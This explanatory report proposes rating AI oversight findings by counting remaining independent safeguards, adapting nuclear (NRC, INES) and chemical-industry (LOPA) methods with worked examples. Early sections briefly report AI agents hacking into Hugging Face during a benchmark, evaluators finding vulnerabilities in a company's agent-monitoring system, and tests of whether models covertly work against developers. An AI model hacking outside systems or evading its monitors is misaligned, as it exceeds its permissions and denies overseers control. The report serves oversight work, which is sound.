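# Rating AI oversight findings by how many independent safeguards remain

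## What is being rated, and why count safeguards?

Counting remaining safeguards is a method for rating how serious a safety deficiency is. When an inspector finds that a measure protecting people from a hazard is missing or does not work, the inspector counts how many other measures would still have to fail before anyone came to harm, rather than calculating the chance of an accident. The fewer measures remain, the more serious the deficiency. Versions of the method exist in nuclear safety, aviation, offshore drilling and process safety, which deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants and refineries. They matter for AI because regulators and outside evaluators are gaining legal powers over the developers of the most capable ("frontier") models and inside access to those developers, and somebody will have to grade what they find.

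### Findings, incidents and severity

A *finding* is a deficiency that an inspector, auditor or evaluator has established, whether or not it has caused harm. An incident is an event, such as when OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity benchmark in 2026 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings on 22 October 2026. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities, which are deficiencies even if no agent ever exploits them.

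The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspects American power reactors, draws a finer distinction between a deficiency, which always lies in how the operator ran the plant, and the condition it leads to. In the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the manual its inspectors use for rating findings, a failed safety pump is a "degraded condition". The operator's failure to write an adequate maintenance procedure for the pump is the deficiency, and it becomes a finding only if it is more than minor. The NRC then rates the finding by the condition it led to. If nobody's poor performance caused the pump to fail, the NRC does not rate the failure under this process, though other procedures may cover it. In AI oversight, a monitor that has stopped recording would be the condition, and a release process that let someone switch it off without review would be the deficiency.

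The NRC first puts reactor events through a separate assessment, which helps staff decide how to respond but was not designed for rating findings. Any deficiency that an event exposes then goes through the ordinary rating process. The separation is useful because a regulator that graded only the damage done would give a clean record to a plant that ran for a year with a broken pump and happened to have no emergency.

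*Severity* is an assessor's grade of how serious a finding is. Its most obvious use is in setting priorities, since an inspectorate with forty findings and enough staff to pursue five has to decide which to pursue first. The NRC also bases enforcement on its ratings, uses them to explain to the public how much a finding matters, and combines them with performance indicators to decide how closely to supervise a plant. Operators can contest a rating at a public conference or in writing, and can appeal it. Each rating therefore needs reasons that someone other than the inspector can check.

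### The extra risk that a deficiency creates

Ideally, the severity of a finding would be the risk it added, meaning the frequency of accidents with the deficiency minus the frequency without it. The NRC estimates this for many reactor findings, mainly by the increase in core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's fuel. An increase of up to one in a million per year makes a finding Green, up to one in 100,000 White, up to one in 10,000 Yellow, and anything above that Red. A second scale, for large early releases of radioactive material, has thresholds ten times lower.

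Suppose that once a year, a driver starts a delivery larger than a storage tank has room for. This is the *initiating event*, the occurrence that starts a scenario and requires the safeguards to act. Three safeguards can prevent a spill: an alarm that prompts the operator to shut the valve, an automatic cutoff that stops the pump, and a pipe near the rim that carries the surplus to a spare tank. Suppose the operator fails to respond one time in ten, and the cutoff and the pipe each fail one time in a hundred. If the three fail independently, the frequency of a spill is 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or once in 100,000 years. An inspector who finds a safeguard broken changes its chance of failing to 1 and multiplies again.

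| What the inspector finds | Safeguards left | Spills per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing broken | 3 | 0.00001 | none |
| Alarm broken | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Cutoff broken | 2 | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| Alarm and cutoff broken | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00999 |

The figures are invented, but two features of the table also hold in real cases. First, each lost safeguard raises the frequency by a factor of ten or a hundred, which is why a simple count can track the risk at all. Second, the count is coarse. A broken alarm and a broken cutoff both leave two safeguards standing, yet the broken cutoff adds eleven times as much risk. The added risk also depends on how long a safeguard is out of order, so a cutoff that was broken for one month added only about a twelfth of the yearly figure. The NRC records the period during which the equipment could not do its job as "exposure time".

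The calculation for a tank fits on one line, but a reactor requires a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model that estimates how often accidents occur by combining the probabilities of initiating events and safeguard failures. Analysts have to list the initiating events, estimate how often each occurs, work out which safeguards must respond to each one, and find evidence for how often those safeguards fail.

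Frontier AI has no trusted model for estimating accident probabilities, and it is hard to see where the numbers for one would come from. A developer can test how often a filter misses harmful requests, but that rate does not give the chance of a miss when a determined attacker or a capable agent is searching for a gap. The closest thing to failure data comes from evaluations, in which researchers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who appears in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), thinks it is very difficult to make such results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford University told NPR that each widening of scope, from a model to a system to several agents together, adds sources of variance. Although neither was discussing accident probabilities, an accident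 model would need evaluation results as inputs and could not be more reliable than they are.

Nuclear engineers have run into the same limits in their own plants. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says it is hard to use probabilistic methods to assess the reliability of software, some types of human error, the influence of organisation and safety culture, and common-cause effects, where one cause disables several safeguards. A reactor also relies on pumps, valves and concrete, for which data exist. The safeguards around an AI model are largely software, people and company procedure, so most of them are hard to assess this way.

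Rating a finding can also take too long. Even with its models, the NRC aims to reach a final decision on findings that may rate above Green within 255 days of identifying the problem. METR published a review of the risk report for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March 2026 and a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 194 days later. A rating that took 255 days could arrive after the developer had moved on to another model.

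### Defence in depth

The alternative to calculating the extra risk is based on how engineers build hazardous plants. *Defence in depth* is the principle of placing several successive safeguards between a hazard and harm, so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. The IAEA group set out five levels for a nuclear plant. Conservative design and good construction keep abnormal operation rare. Control and surveillance systems catch deviations that still occur. Engineered safety systems deal with the accidents that the designers planned for, and accident management limits accidents outside those plans. The last level is emergency response outside the site, after radioactive material has escaped. The aim is to stop a failure at one level, or even at several, from spreading to the levels behind it, and the group called the independence of the levels "a key element" in achieving this.

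The arrangement also makes a plant's safety easier to check. An inspector will probably never see a safeguard fail if it fails only once in a million demands, so nobody can confirm that rate from experience. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in a hundred demands will all fail together only once in a million, and a few hundred tests of each will show whether the individual rates are about right. The IAEA group made the general point that where levels are few, or not fully independent, each has to be more reliable, and the data to prove that reliability are scarce and highly uncertain.

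To rate a finding, an assessor takes one scenario at a time and looks for *layers*. A layer is a safeguard, or group of safeguards, that can stop the scenario on its own and does not depend on the other layers counted. The remaining layers are those that would still have to fail, given the deficiency, for the harm to occur. Under the proposal for AI, a finding is more serious when fewer independent layers remain. In the tank example, the inspector who finds the cutoff broken can report two remaining layers without knowing any failure rates.

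The rating cannot depend on the count alone, because two remaining layers are more reassuring for a tank of rainwater than for a tank of petrol. The international scale for nuclear events therefore considers the number of layers together with the worst harm physically possible. A mild rating lowers the priority of a repair, but the fault must still be repaired. The IAEA group stated explicitly that having several elements of defence does not justify continued operation without one of them.

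### Who can produce findings about AI

As of early December 2026, outsiders have three main ways to establish a deficiency at a frontier developer, and these are at very different stages.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documentation from providers of general-purpose AI models, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, with additional questions for providers of models that the AI Act classes as carrying systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the Office may evaluate a model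 itself if the answers are insufficient (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their recent safety incidents, and that an open letter had urged the EU to go beyond information requests to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The Office has the power to make findings about frontier models, but it still appears to be gathering information and has not yet made a finding public.

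Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance and assess their internal controls. They must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so a developer would be deviating from its framework if the auditor could not find a safeguard promised in it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.

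The auditor must explain each deviation from the act and recommend improvements. Incidents must be reported separately to the state within 72 hours. The duties that Levi and colleagues list do not include grading the deviations, so an audit report could list a missing training record and a disabled monitor with no ranking of their seriousness. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) mentions four "AI Assurance Levels" published by AVERI, an auditing institute that endorsed the bill. These levels grade the assurance that an audit provides, not the seriousness of its findings.

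The third route, which is voluntary, is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic had earlier named the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

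OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, on narrower terms. Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will study the internals of models. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they will have much less access than an employee and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The second objection is the more serious one for counting safeguards, because an evaluator who sees one training run or one set of tests can report a deficiency there but cannot say how many other safeguards remain.

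A count of layers would give the finding a meaningful severity only if it is clear what may be counted and the things counted fail independently, whoever writes the finding. A sign on the tank telling drivers to check the level is a safeguard of a sort, but few engineers would count it as equal to the cutoff, and AI developers list many measures whose status is no clearer. If the alarm and the cutoff take their reading from the same float, a stuck float disables both, so an inspector who counted three layers should have counted only two.

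## How does the nuclear event scale turn remaining layers into a rating?

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is a public scale for rating events involving radiation, and the rating depends partly on counting layers. Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990, after nuclear accidents in the 1980s drew international press coverage. They wanted a scale like those for earthquakes, so that a rating would mean the same in every country. The rules for assessors are in the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), usually called the 2008 edition. In April 2018, participants from 51 countries reviewed a draft revision that drew on the Fukushima accident (IAEA, 2018). *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a web page by the Australian radiation regulator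 ARPANSA, still refers to the 2008 edition as the applicable one.

INES has seven levels, and its designers wanted each to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and Level 0 is for events without safety significance. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster is at Level 7, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident is at Level 5, and a single death from radiation is at Level 4. Assessors consider harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside a facility, and the loss of defence in depth. The highest of the three results becomes the rating.

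Most events harm nobody, and the IAEA included defence in depth so that they would not all be rated Level 0. A loss of defence in depth can reach Level 3 at most, because it only makes an accident more likely. The discovery of a deficiency can also count as an "event". In one of the manual's worked examples, a regulatory inspection found that nobody had fully analysed what a burst pipe in the turbine building would flood, and the IAEA rates this at Level 1.

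The nuclear event scale has three methods for rating a loss of defence in depth. One is for transport and radiation sources, and another is for power reactors in operation. The third, the "safety layers approach", is for power reactors in cold shutdown and most other facilities, including fuel plants, research reactors and accelerators. Under this approach, the assessor works out how bad an accident could have been, counts the layers that remain, reads a basic rating from a table, and then considers raising it by one level.

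### How bad could the accident have been?

The assessor starts with the *maximum potential consequences*, the worst harm physically possible if every relevant safeguard failed. These fall into one of three bands on the scale: Levels 5 to 7, Levels 3 to 4, or Levels 1 to 2. The band depends on how much radioactive material is present, what form it is in and what could disperse it. A power reactor belongs in the top band even when it is shut down. A research reactor of about one megawatt or less holds too little material to cause anything above Level 4. An irradiator, which exposes food or other goods to intense radiation, usually belongs in the middle band, because someone who walked in while it was running could receive a fatal dose.

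The assessor must consider any physically possible accident, not just the scenarios in the operator's safety analysis. The IAEA gives no reason for this rule, but it keeps the assessor from counting safeguards twice. A safety analysis normally assumes that some safeguards work, so an assessor who took the worst case from it would credit them once for making the accident smaller and again as remaining layers.

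The worst case depends on the type of work, not the details of the event. A site that reprocesses fuel and stores waste has a separate worst case for each activity, so the rating for a fault in the waste store uses the worst case for waste storage.

The band also limits the rating. If the worst accident a facility could cause is Level 3 or 4, it can receive at most Level 2 for lost safeguards, even if none are left. If the worst possible accident is Level 2 or below, the maximum rating is Level 1.

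### What counts as a layer?

The assessor then groups the safeguards into layers and counts those that still work. Safeguards can include shield doors, cooling systems, written procedures and alarms that staff respond to. The IAEA says assessors have to use judgement, but it gives them several rules.

Some of the rules prevent double counting. An interlock is a device that blocks an action, such as opening a door, while conditions are dangerous. If two instruments send their readings through a single interlock, all three count together as one layer, because a failed interlock makes both readings useless. Two pumps that can each supply all the cooling count as two layers. They count as only one if both depend on a single power supply with no backup, because losing it stops both. By the same reasoning, two half-capacity pumps would count as one layer, because both have to run.

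Layers can also depend on the same person. Several pieces of equipment may each be able to cool a reactor, but if all of them need the same operator to respond to the same alarm, there may be only one effective layer. Before counting two written procedures as separate layers, an assessor has to check how independent they are and whether each is reliable enough to count at all.

Detecting a leak does not stop it, so surveillance counts as a layer only if staff check often enough to catch the problem in time and have a reliable way to correct it.

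Confinement, such as a containment building, counts only if it moves the worst case into a lower band. In a small research reactor, melted fuel is a Level 4 accident whether or not the building holds in the radioactive material, so the assessor does not count the building. The IAEA's advisory group made emergency response outside the site the last of its five levels of defence, but the assessor never counts it because it affects how much harm an accident does and cannot prevent the accident.

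Extra time can add layers. If staff have many hours to restore cooling and need only one hour, they may be able to repair a pump or bring in water by fire hose. The assessor may count such measures if procedures for them exist. If staff would have a wide range of feasible measures, the IAEA treats the extra time as one highly reliable layer, even if nobody has written down every measure in detail.

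A layer should also have a *probability of failure on demand* of about 0.01, meaning it fails about once in every 100 times it is needed. Counting layers makes sense only if they are about equally reliable, and a safeguard that failed one time in five would inflate the count. If the evidence is limited, the assessor should assume the lower count. In one case, a research reactor's power surged to about three times its maximum during refuelling, and an automatic shutdown on excess power stopped the surge. Staff had bypassed another shutdown system and forgotten to turn it back on. The IAEA's description gives no details of the shutdown system that worked, so that system counts as one layer unless somebody can show that it had two or more separate, working channels.

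A few safeguards are much better than one failure in 100, and the IAEA handles these separately as *high-integrity layers*. Examples are a reactor's pressure vessel and cooling by natural convection, which needs no pump. A high-integrity layer must meet three conditions:

- it can cope with every relevant fault that the designers planned for, and the facility's safety case relies on it to be especially dependable;
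- monitoring or inspection would reveal any deterioration;
- if it did deteriorate, staff would have a clear way to respond, through a prepared procedure or a long time for repairs.

Administrative controls do not normally qualify. A procedure qualifies only if staff have a very long time to carry it out, long enough to correct mistakes, and if they have many possible actions to choose from.

An event at a 100-kilowatt research reactor shows why the separate treatment is needed. A pipe broke and the pump emptied part of the cooling pool, but the designers had placed the suction pipe so that a large volume of water would remain. That water was the only layer left to shield workers from radiation. Counting layers in the ordinary way would have put the event at Level 2, the maximum for such a reactor. The IAEA rates it at Level 0 because the water level would take many days to fall significantly,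 operators would notice, and they could add water in several ways.

### From the count to the basic rating

With the band and the count, the assessor can read the basic rating from the table below.

| Remaining layers | Worst case at Levels 5 to 7 | Worst case at Levels 3 to 4 | Worst case at Levels 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

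In the top band of consequences, the rating rises by one level each time the number of remaining layers drops by one, from four down to one. Moving down one band has about the same effect on the rating as adding one layer, so a small research reactor with two layers left gets the same rating as a shut-down power reactor with three.

The bottom row combines one remaining layer with none, which is probably where the table loses the most detail. The summary chart in the previous edition, the IAEA's *The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) User's Manual* (2001), described Level 3 as a near accident with "no safety layers remaining", although its caption called the criteria broad indicators only. In the 2008 table, a facility in the top band reaches Level 3 with one layer remaining, so an inspector who found that layer broken too could not raise the rating.

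When one event threatens two kinds of harm, the assessor rates each separately. At a plutonium recycling plant, 31 kg of hot plutonium nitrate leaked from a pipe over about a day and formed crystals on the floor. If the material in the pipe had been more concentrated, a nuclear chain reaction might have started. For a release outside the plant, the worst case was Level 5, and two layers remained, the concrete cell and the surrounding building with its ventilation. For the workers, the worst case was a fatal dose at Level 4, and no layers remained to protect them from a chain reaction. The table gives a rating of Level 2 for both.

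Some events can be rated without the table. Many facilities have authorised limits, which specify how much safety equipment must be working and how long staff may operate with less. If somebody finds a safeguard degraded but still within those limits, and no event has required it, the basic rating is 0. The basic rating is also 0 if an event occurs that the designers expected during the facility's life, and all the safeguards for it were available and worked.

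The assessor may also lower a rating if a layer was out of action for a very short time compared with the interval between its tests. The IAEA's example is a couple of hours for a component that staff test monthly. The table doesn't otherwise account for duration so, unlike a calculation of added risk, it can give the same rating to a layer missing for a month and one missing for a year.

Cracks and small leaks need another step, since a cracked pipe may still work. If the crack is larger than the inspection programme allows for, the assessor rates the event as if the pipe had broken, then lowers the rating according to how likely the break was. The size of the reduction is a matter of judgement.

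### Raising the rating by one level

The basic rating reflects only the equipment and procedures that failed. An assessor can add one level if the event exposed a wider weakness, and the IAEA accepts three reasons for doing so.

A *common-cause failure* suggests that the remaining safeguards may share the same weakness and be less reliable than they look. Poor procedures can have the same effect, because wrong instructions may lead staff to defeat several layers at once. At Three Mile Island, the operators' instructions for emergency cooling did not fit the kind of coolant loss they faced. A poor safety culture means the organisation does not give safety the priority it needs. Signs include staff breaking a procedure without approval, an accumulation of human errors, and a repeat of an earlier event from which the operator failed to learn.

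An electrical fault at a power reactor illustrates the increase. A voltage surge knocked out two of four backup power units, which prevented two of the four emergency diesel generators from connecting. The other two supplied more than enough cooling, and the basic rating was Level 1. Investigators found that the surge could easily have knocked out all four units, so the IAEA raises the rating to Level 2.

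The increase is limited to one level, however many reasons apply, and it cannot take the rating past the ceiling for the facility. A weakness that has already lowered the count cannot raise the rating a second time. The rating may reach the ceiling only if one more event, such as another component failing, would have caused an accident.

The last condition prevented an increase in the rating at a fuel fabrication plant, where the normal ventilation lost power and the emergency ventilation failed to start because the two shared a weakness in their electrical supplies. Staff broke procedure and worked for over an hour without ventilation. Two layers remained, the automatic firefighting systems and the building itself, and the worst case was Level 4, so the basic rating was Level 1. The IAEA leaves the rating at Level 1 despite the common cause and the broken procedure, because an accident would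 have required a fire, a failure of the firefighting systems and a problem with containment.

One level is therefore a modest penalty for a shared cause, and it does not replace careful counting. An assessor who already knows that three safeguards depend on one power supply should reflect this in the count, where it can change the rating by more than one level.

### One cooling fault with three ratings

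The fuel in a reactor keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it still needs cooling. In one series of IAEA examples, coolant flows through two heat exchangers, each with its own suction line. Each line has two isolation valves, which close automatically if the pressure gets too high. The pressure rises, the valves close and cooling stops. An alarm alerts the operators, who bring the pressure down and reopen the valves before the temperature passes its limit.

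In the first version, the steam generators could also have removed heat, but they are open for maintenance. The reactor has been shut down for some time, and the coolant would take five hours to reach its temperature limit.

The reactor is in the top band, as all power reactors are. The assessor then counts the layers. The two cooling lines are two layers of hardware, but neither works until the operators reopen the valves, which would normally reduce the count to one. Because the operators have five hours, however, the IAEA treats their procedure as more reliable than an ordinary layer, so the count depends on the hardware and two layers remain. The table then gives Level 2. The assessor cannot raise this to Level 3, because one further failure would not have caused an accident.

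In the second version, the equipment and the fault are the same, but the reactor has only just shut down, so the fuel is producing more heat and the operators have less time. Reducing the pressure and reopening the valves is a complex job, and the IAEA no longer trusts the procedure to be more reliable than the hardware. Both cooling lines depend on that procedure, so there is only one effective layer and the rating is Level 3.

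The steam generators are available in the third version. Any heating would be slow enough that the operators would even have time to repair the cooling system. The IAEA counts four independent layers of hardware and rates the event at Level 0.

The ratings run from 0 to 3, even though in every version the same valves closed, the same alarm sounded and nobody was harmed. To produce them, the assessor had to know which safeguards the plant had, how much time the operators had, and what they had to do to make each safeguard work. A single rise in pressure had just stopped both cooling lines, and they count as two layers in the first version only because the operators could restore either one.

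The hardest judgement in these cases is how far to trust people. At a nuclear recycling plant, a fault sent highly radioactive liquid into an unshielded pipe while staff were taking samples. Their personal dosimeters and two kinds of fixed alarm sounded, and a radiation technician was there to warn them. All four warnings depended on the staff reacting, much as both cooling lines depended on the operators. The IAEA still counts at least three independent layers, because several trained people were present and were extremely unlikely to all ignore every alarm. The entry then gives a basic rating of Level 1 and an overall rating of Level 0, without explaining the difference. The worst case was Level 3, so the table gives 0, and the Level 1 appears to be a mistake. A second assessor should probably check every rating, since even the IAEA's own specialists appear to have misread a table with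 four rows.

### Why operating reactors use a different method

Operators of power reactors around the world analyse safety in much the same way. Each reactor has a list of possible initiating events, sorted by predicted frequency, which the IAEA uses for reactors in operation. An initiating event is "expected" if it is predicted to occur more than once in 100 years, "possible" if between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, and "unlikely" if less often than that.

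The assessor judges whether a safety function, such as cooling the fuel, could still be performed, rather than counting layers. "Full" means that all the equipment for the function works. "Minimum required" means that enough works to satisfy the operating limits. "Adequate" means that at least one system could still do the job, and "inadequate" means that none could. The assessor doesn't need to establish the worst case, since every power reactor is in the top band. The assessor then uses one of two tables, shown together here, depending on whether the initiating event has happened.

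| State of the safety function | Happened: expected | Happened: possible | Happened: unlikely | Did not happen: expected | Did not happen: possible | Did not happen: unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum required | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adequate | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Inadequate | 3+ | 3+ | 3+ | 3 | 2 | 1 |

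Where the table offers a choice, the assessor decides by how much spare equipment was left. The entry "3+" means that an accident has happened and its actual consequences may raise the rating. In the top row, a rare initiating event rates Level 2 even if every safeguard works, because preventing such events is part of defence in depth, and that part has failed.

The manual illustrates the method with a reactor that has four diesel generators in case it loses power from the grid, which is an expected event. The rating is Level 0 if the grid fails and all four start, or if one generator fails a test while the other three and the grid are available. If staff discover that all four have been unavailable for a month while the reactor was running, and there were no other safeguards, the rating is probably Level 3. This is true even though the grid never failed in that month, because it easily could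 have.

Frequency matters most for safeguards that a plant rarely needs. In the case of the burst pipe and the flooding, the IAEA judged the cooling function inadequate, meaning that no system could have provided the cooling needed. The rating was still only Level 1, because a major pipe rupture of that kind is unlikely. An assessor using the layer table would have found no layers left in the top band and arrived at Level 3. The layers approach lets assessors consider the likelihood of external hazards such as earthquakes and floods, but its table does not account for frequency in general. It will therefore tend to overrate a missing safeguard against a very rare event. That error would be hard to correct for frontier AI, because there is no agreed list of initiating events and their frequencies.

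Frequency can also keep an assessor from rating a short outage too leniently. Ice once blocked the water intake of a power station, leaving one reactor without its on-site backup power for about an hour. The IAEA does not lower the Level 3 rating for the short duration, because the cold weather made a loss of grid power likely. The reactor did lose grid power about an hour after the first backup generators returned to service.

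### What the scale is for

Under the IAEA's method, the assessor judges how likely the event was to lead to an accident by considering which further safeguards would have had to fail, "not by using probabilistic techniques directly". The method still uses probability indirectly, since the once-in-100 standard for a layer is itself a probability.

The IAEA designed INES to help specialists, journalists and the public understand one another. It encourages countries to report events at Level 2 and above within 24 hours if possible, with a provisional rating if the facts are still unclear. The NRC allows itself far longer for its more serious findings, but its ratings have regulatory consequences, unlike a provisional INES rating.

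INES ratings are also unsuitable for comparing the safety of different plants, companies or countries. Events at Level 2 and above are too rare for meaningful statistics, and countries differ in how they report minor ones. Governments should not use the scale to decide which events operators must report or how to respond to an emergency. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's manual added that the scale was a poor basis for choosing which events to learn from, because minor events can teach important lessons. An AI regulator that used a layer count to decide which findings to investigate could miss similar lessons.

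INES does not apply to security-related events or to malicious acts that deliberately expose people to radiation. Its worked examples involve faulty circuit boards, closed valves and tired or badly instructed staff, whereas an attacker on an AI system would search for the weakest remaining layer.

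## What must a safeguard prove before process safety counts it?

On the nuclear event scale, a layer should fail only about once in 100 demands, but the assessor mostly has to judge whether a particular alarm or procedure is that good. The chemical industry has more detailed rules as part of *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), which companies developed during the 1990s. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published a book on the method in 2001. Companies use LOPA mainly to decide whether a plant has enough layers, but they can use the same calculation to work out how much the risk rises when an inspector finds a broken layer.

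Kazarians and Busby (2018), in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry*, explain why companies wanted layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Teams of engineers already went through plants section by section, identifying what could go wrong and judging from experience how likely and severe each accident would be. Different teams judged similar scenarios differently, so one plant might get an extra safeguard that a similar plant did not. A full probabilistic risk assessment took too much time and labour for everyday use. LOPA is a compromise between the team reviews and a full assessment, and California now requires its oil refineries to use it or something similar.

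### One cause and one consequence at a time

Each analysis covers a single initiating event and a single consequence. The analyst estimates how many times a year the event occurs, then multiplies by the probability of failure on demand of every layer that could stop it:

*F = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

Here *f* is the number of initiating events per year, each *p* is the chance that one layer fails when needed, and *F* is the number of accidents per year.

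If a driver starts too large a delivery to the storage tank from earlier only once in ten years, *f* is 0.1. With the same failure probabilities (0.1 for the alarm, 0.01 each for the automatic cutoff and the overflow pipe), the spill frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one spill in a million years.

| Layer lost | Layers left | Spills per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.000001 | none |
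| Alarm | 2 | 0.00001 | 10 times |
| Cutoff | 2 | 0.0001 | 100 times |
| Overflow pipe | 2 | 0.0001 | 100 times |

A plain count gives two layers in each of the last three rows, but companies can show the difference by counting factors of ten instead. The alarm counts as one factor, and the cutoff and the pipe count as two each. The intact tank has five, the tank without its alarm has four, and the tank without its cutoff has three. To keep the sums this simple, analysts normally err on the side of caution and round each failure rate up to a power of ten, so they treat a layer that fails 7% of the time as failing 10% of the time.

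The company compares the result with a target its management set in advance. In Kazarians and Busby's example, the target is one accident in 100,000 years if several people could die, and one in 10,000 years if one person could. Suppose a spill from the tank could kill several people. With all its safeguards in place, the tank spills a tenth as often as the target allows, and without the alarm it still just meets the target. Without the cutoff, it spills ten times too often, so the company would need another layer that fails no more than one time in ten.

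Companies often give analysts a list of standard failure rates and ask them to justify any departure from it. In Kazarians and Busby's list of typical values, a control loop fails about once in ten years, a spring-operated relief valve fails one time in 100, and people fail to respond properly to an abnormal condition one time in ten. An alarm that depends on a person can therefore count as a layer in LOPA even though it falls well short of the nuclear scale's standard.

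To estimate the frequency of deaths instead of spills, an analyst also multiplies by the chance that the vapour ignites and the chance that somebody is close enough to be hurt. AIChE calls these factors "conditional modifiers" and distinguishes them from layers; they are not safeguards that an inspector could find broken.

Looking at one scenario at a time can hide how much a plant depends on a single safeguard. If ten causes could each make the tank spill once in a million years, it will spill about once in 100,000 years. Kazarians and Busby advise companies to check which scenarios depend on the same safeguards, and to consider making a safeguard more reliable if many scenarios depend on it. So a finding about a widely shared safeguard is more serious than it looks in any one scenario.

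### The tests a layer has to pass

The multiplication is correct only if every safeguard in it qualifies. The three basic tests are that a safeguard must be effective against the scenario, independent of the initiating event and of the other safeguards, and auditable. Kazarians and Busby report that the list has grown from three criteria to seven since 2001. The seven that CCPS now gives are independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change.

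Much of the public evidence on how companies apply these tests comes from Britain. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour ignited and exploded. Operators of similar sites later sent the safety regulator LOPA studies of their tanks. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) assessed 15 of them for the regulator and described seven in detail. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) covered a second round, which companies wrote after the industry and regulators published joint guidance.

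#### Effectiveness

A layer has to do the whole job, from detecting the problem to stopping it in time, which CCPS calls functionality. An alarm counts only as part of a layer that also includes a working sensor, a person who responds and a valve that closes. Chambers and Pearson found that many studies listed an "independent alarm layer" without describing how anyone would respond or how the flow of fuel would stop.

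Leaving parts of a layer out of its failure estimate makes the layer look more reliable than it is. In one study that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, the alarm equipment failed one time in ten and so did the operator. The layer works only if both work, so it fails with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.19, nearly twice the figure for the equipment alone.

Effectiveness also depends on the scenario. As Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* points out, the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario and not in another. Bridges and Casarez (2020), in *LOPA in Action*, give a worked case in which the feed pumps to a reactor stop by mistake about once in ten years. Hot liquid at about 80 times atmospheric pressure could then flow backwards into a feed drum and burst it, probably killing someone. The plant has five kinds of safeguard:

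| Safeguard | Counted? | Reason or failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal control system | No | It would open a valve that does not help |
| Operators | No | The drum could burst within seconds |
| Two check valves, which block reverse flow | No | Nobody inspects or tests them |
| Automatic shutoff valve | Yes | 0.1 |
| Pair of relief valves | Yes | 0.001 |

With the two safeguards that count, the drum bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years, which is a tenth of the target rate. The check valves are designed for this problem and may well work, but the analysts give them no credit because nobody has evidence that they do.

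#### Independence

Bridges and Casarez use a strict test of independence, under which no single failure may disable two layers and the initiating event may not disable any. The test covers everything a layer needs to work, down to the small pipes that connect a sensor to the vessel.

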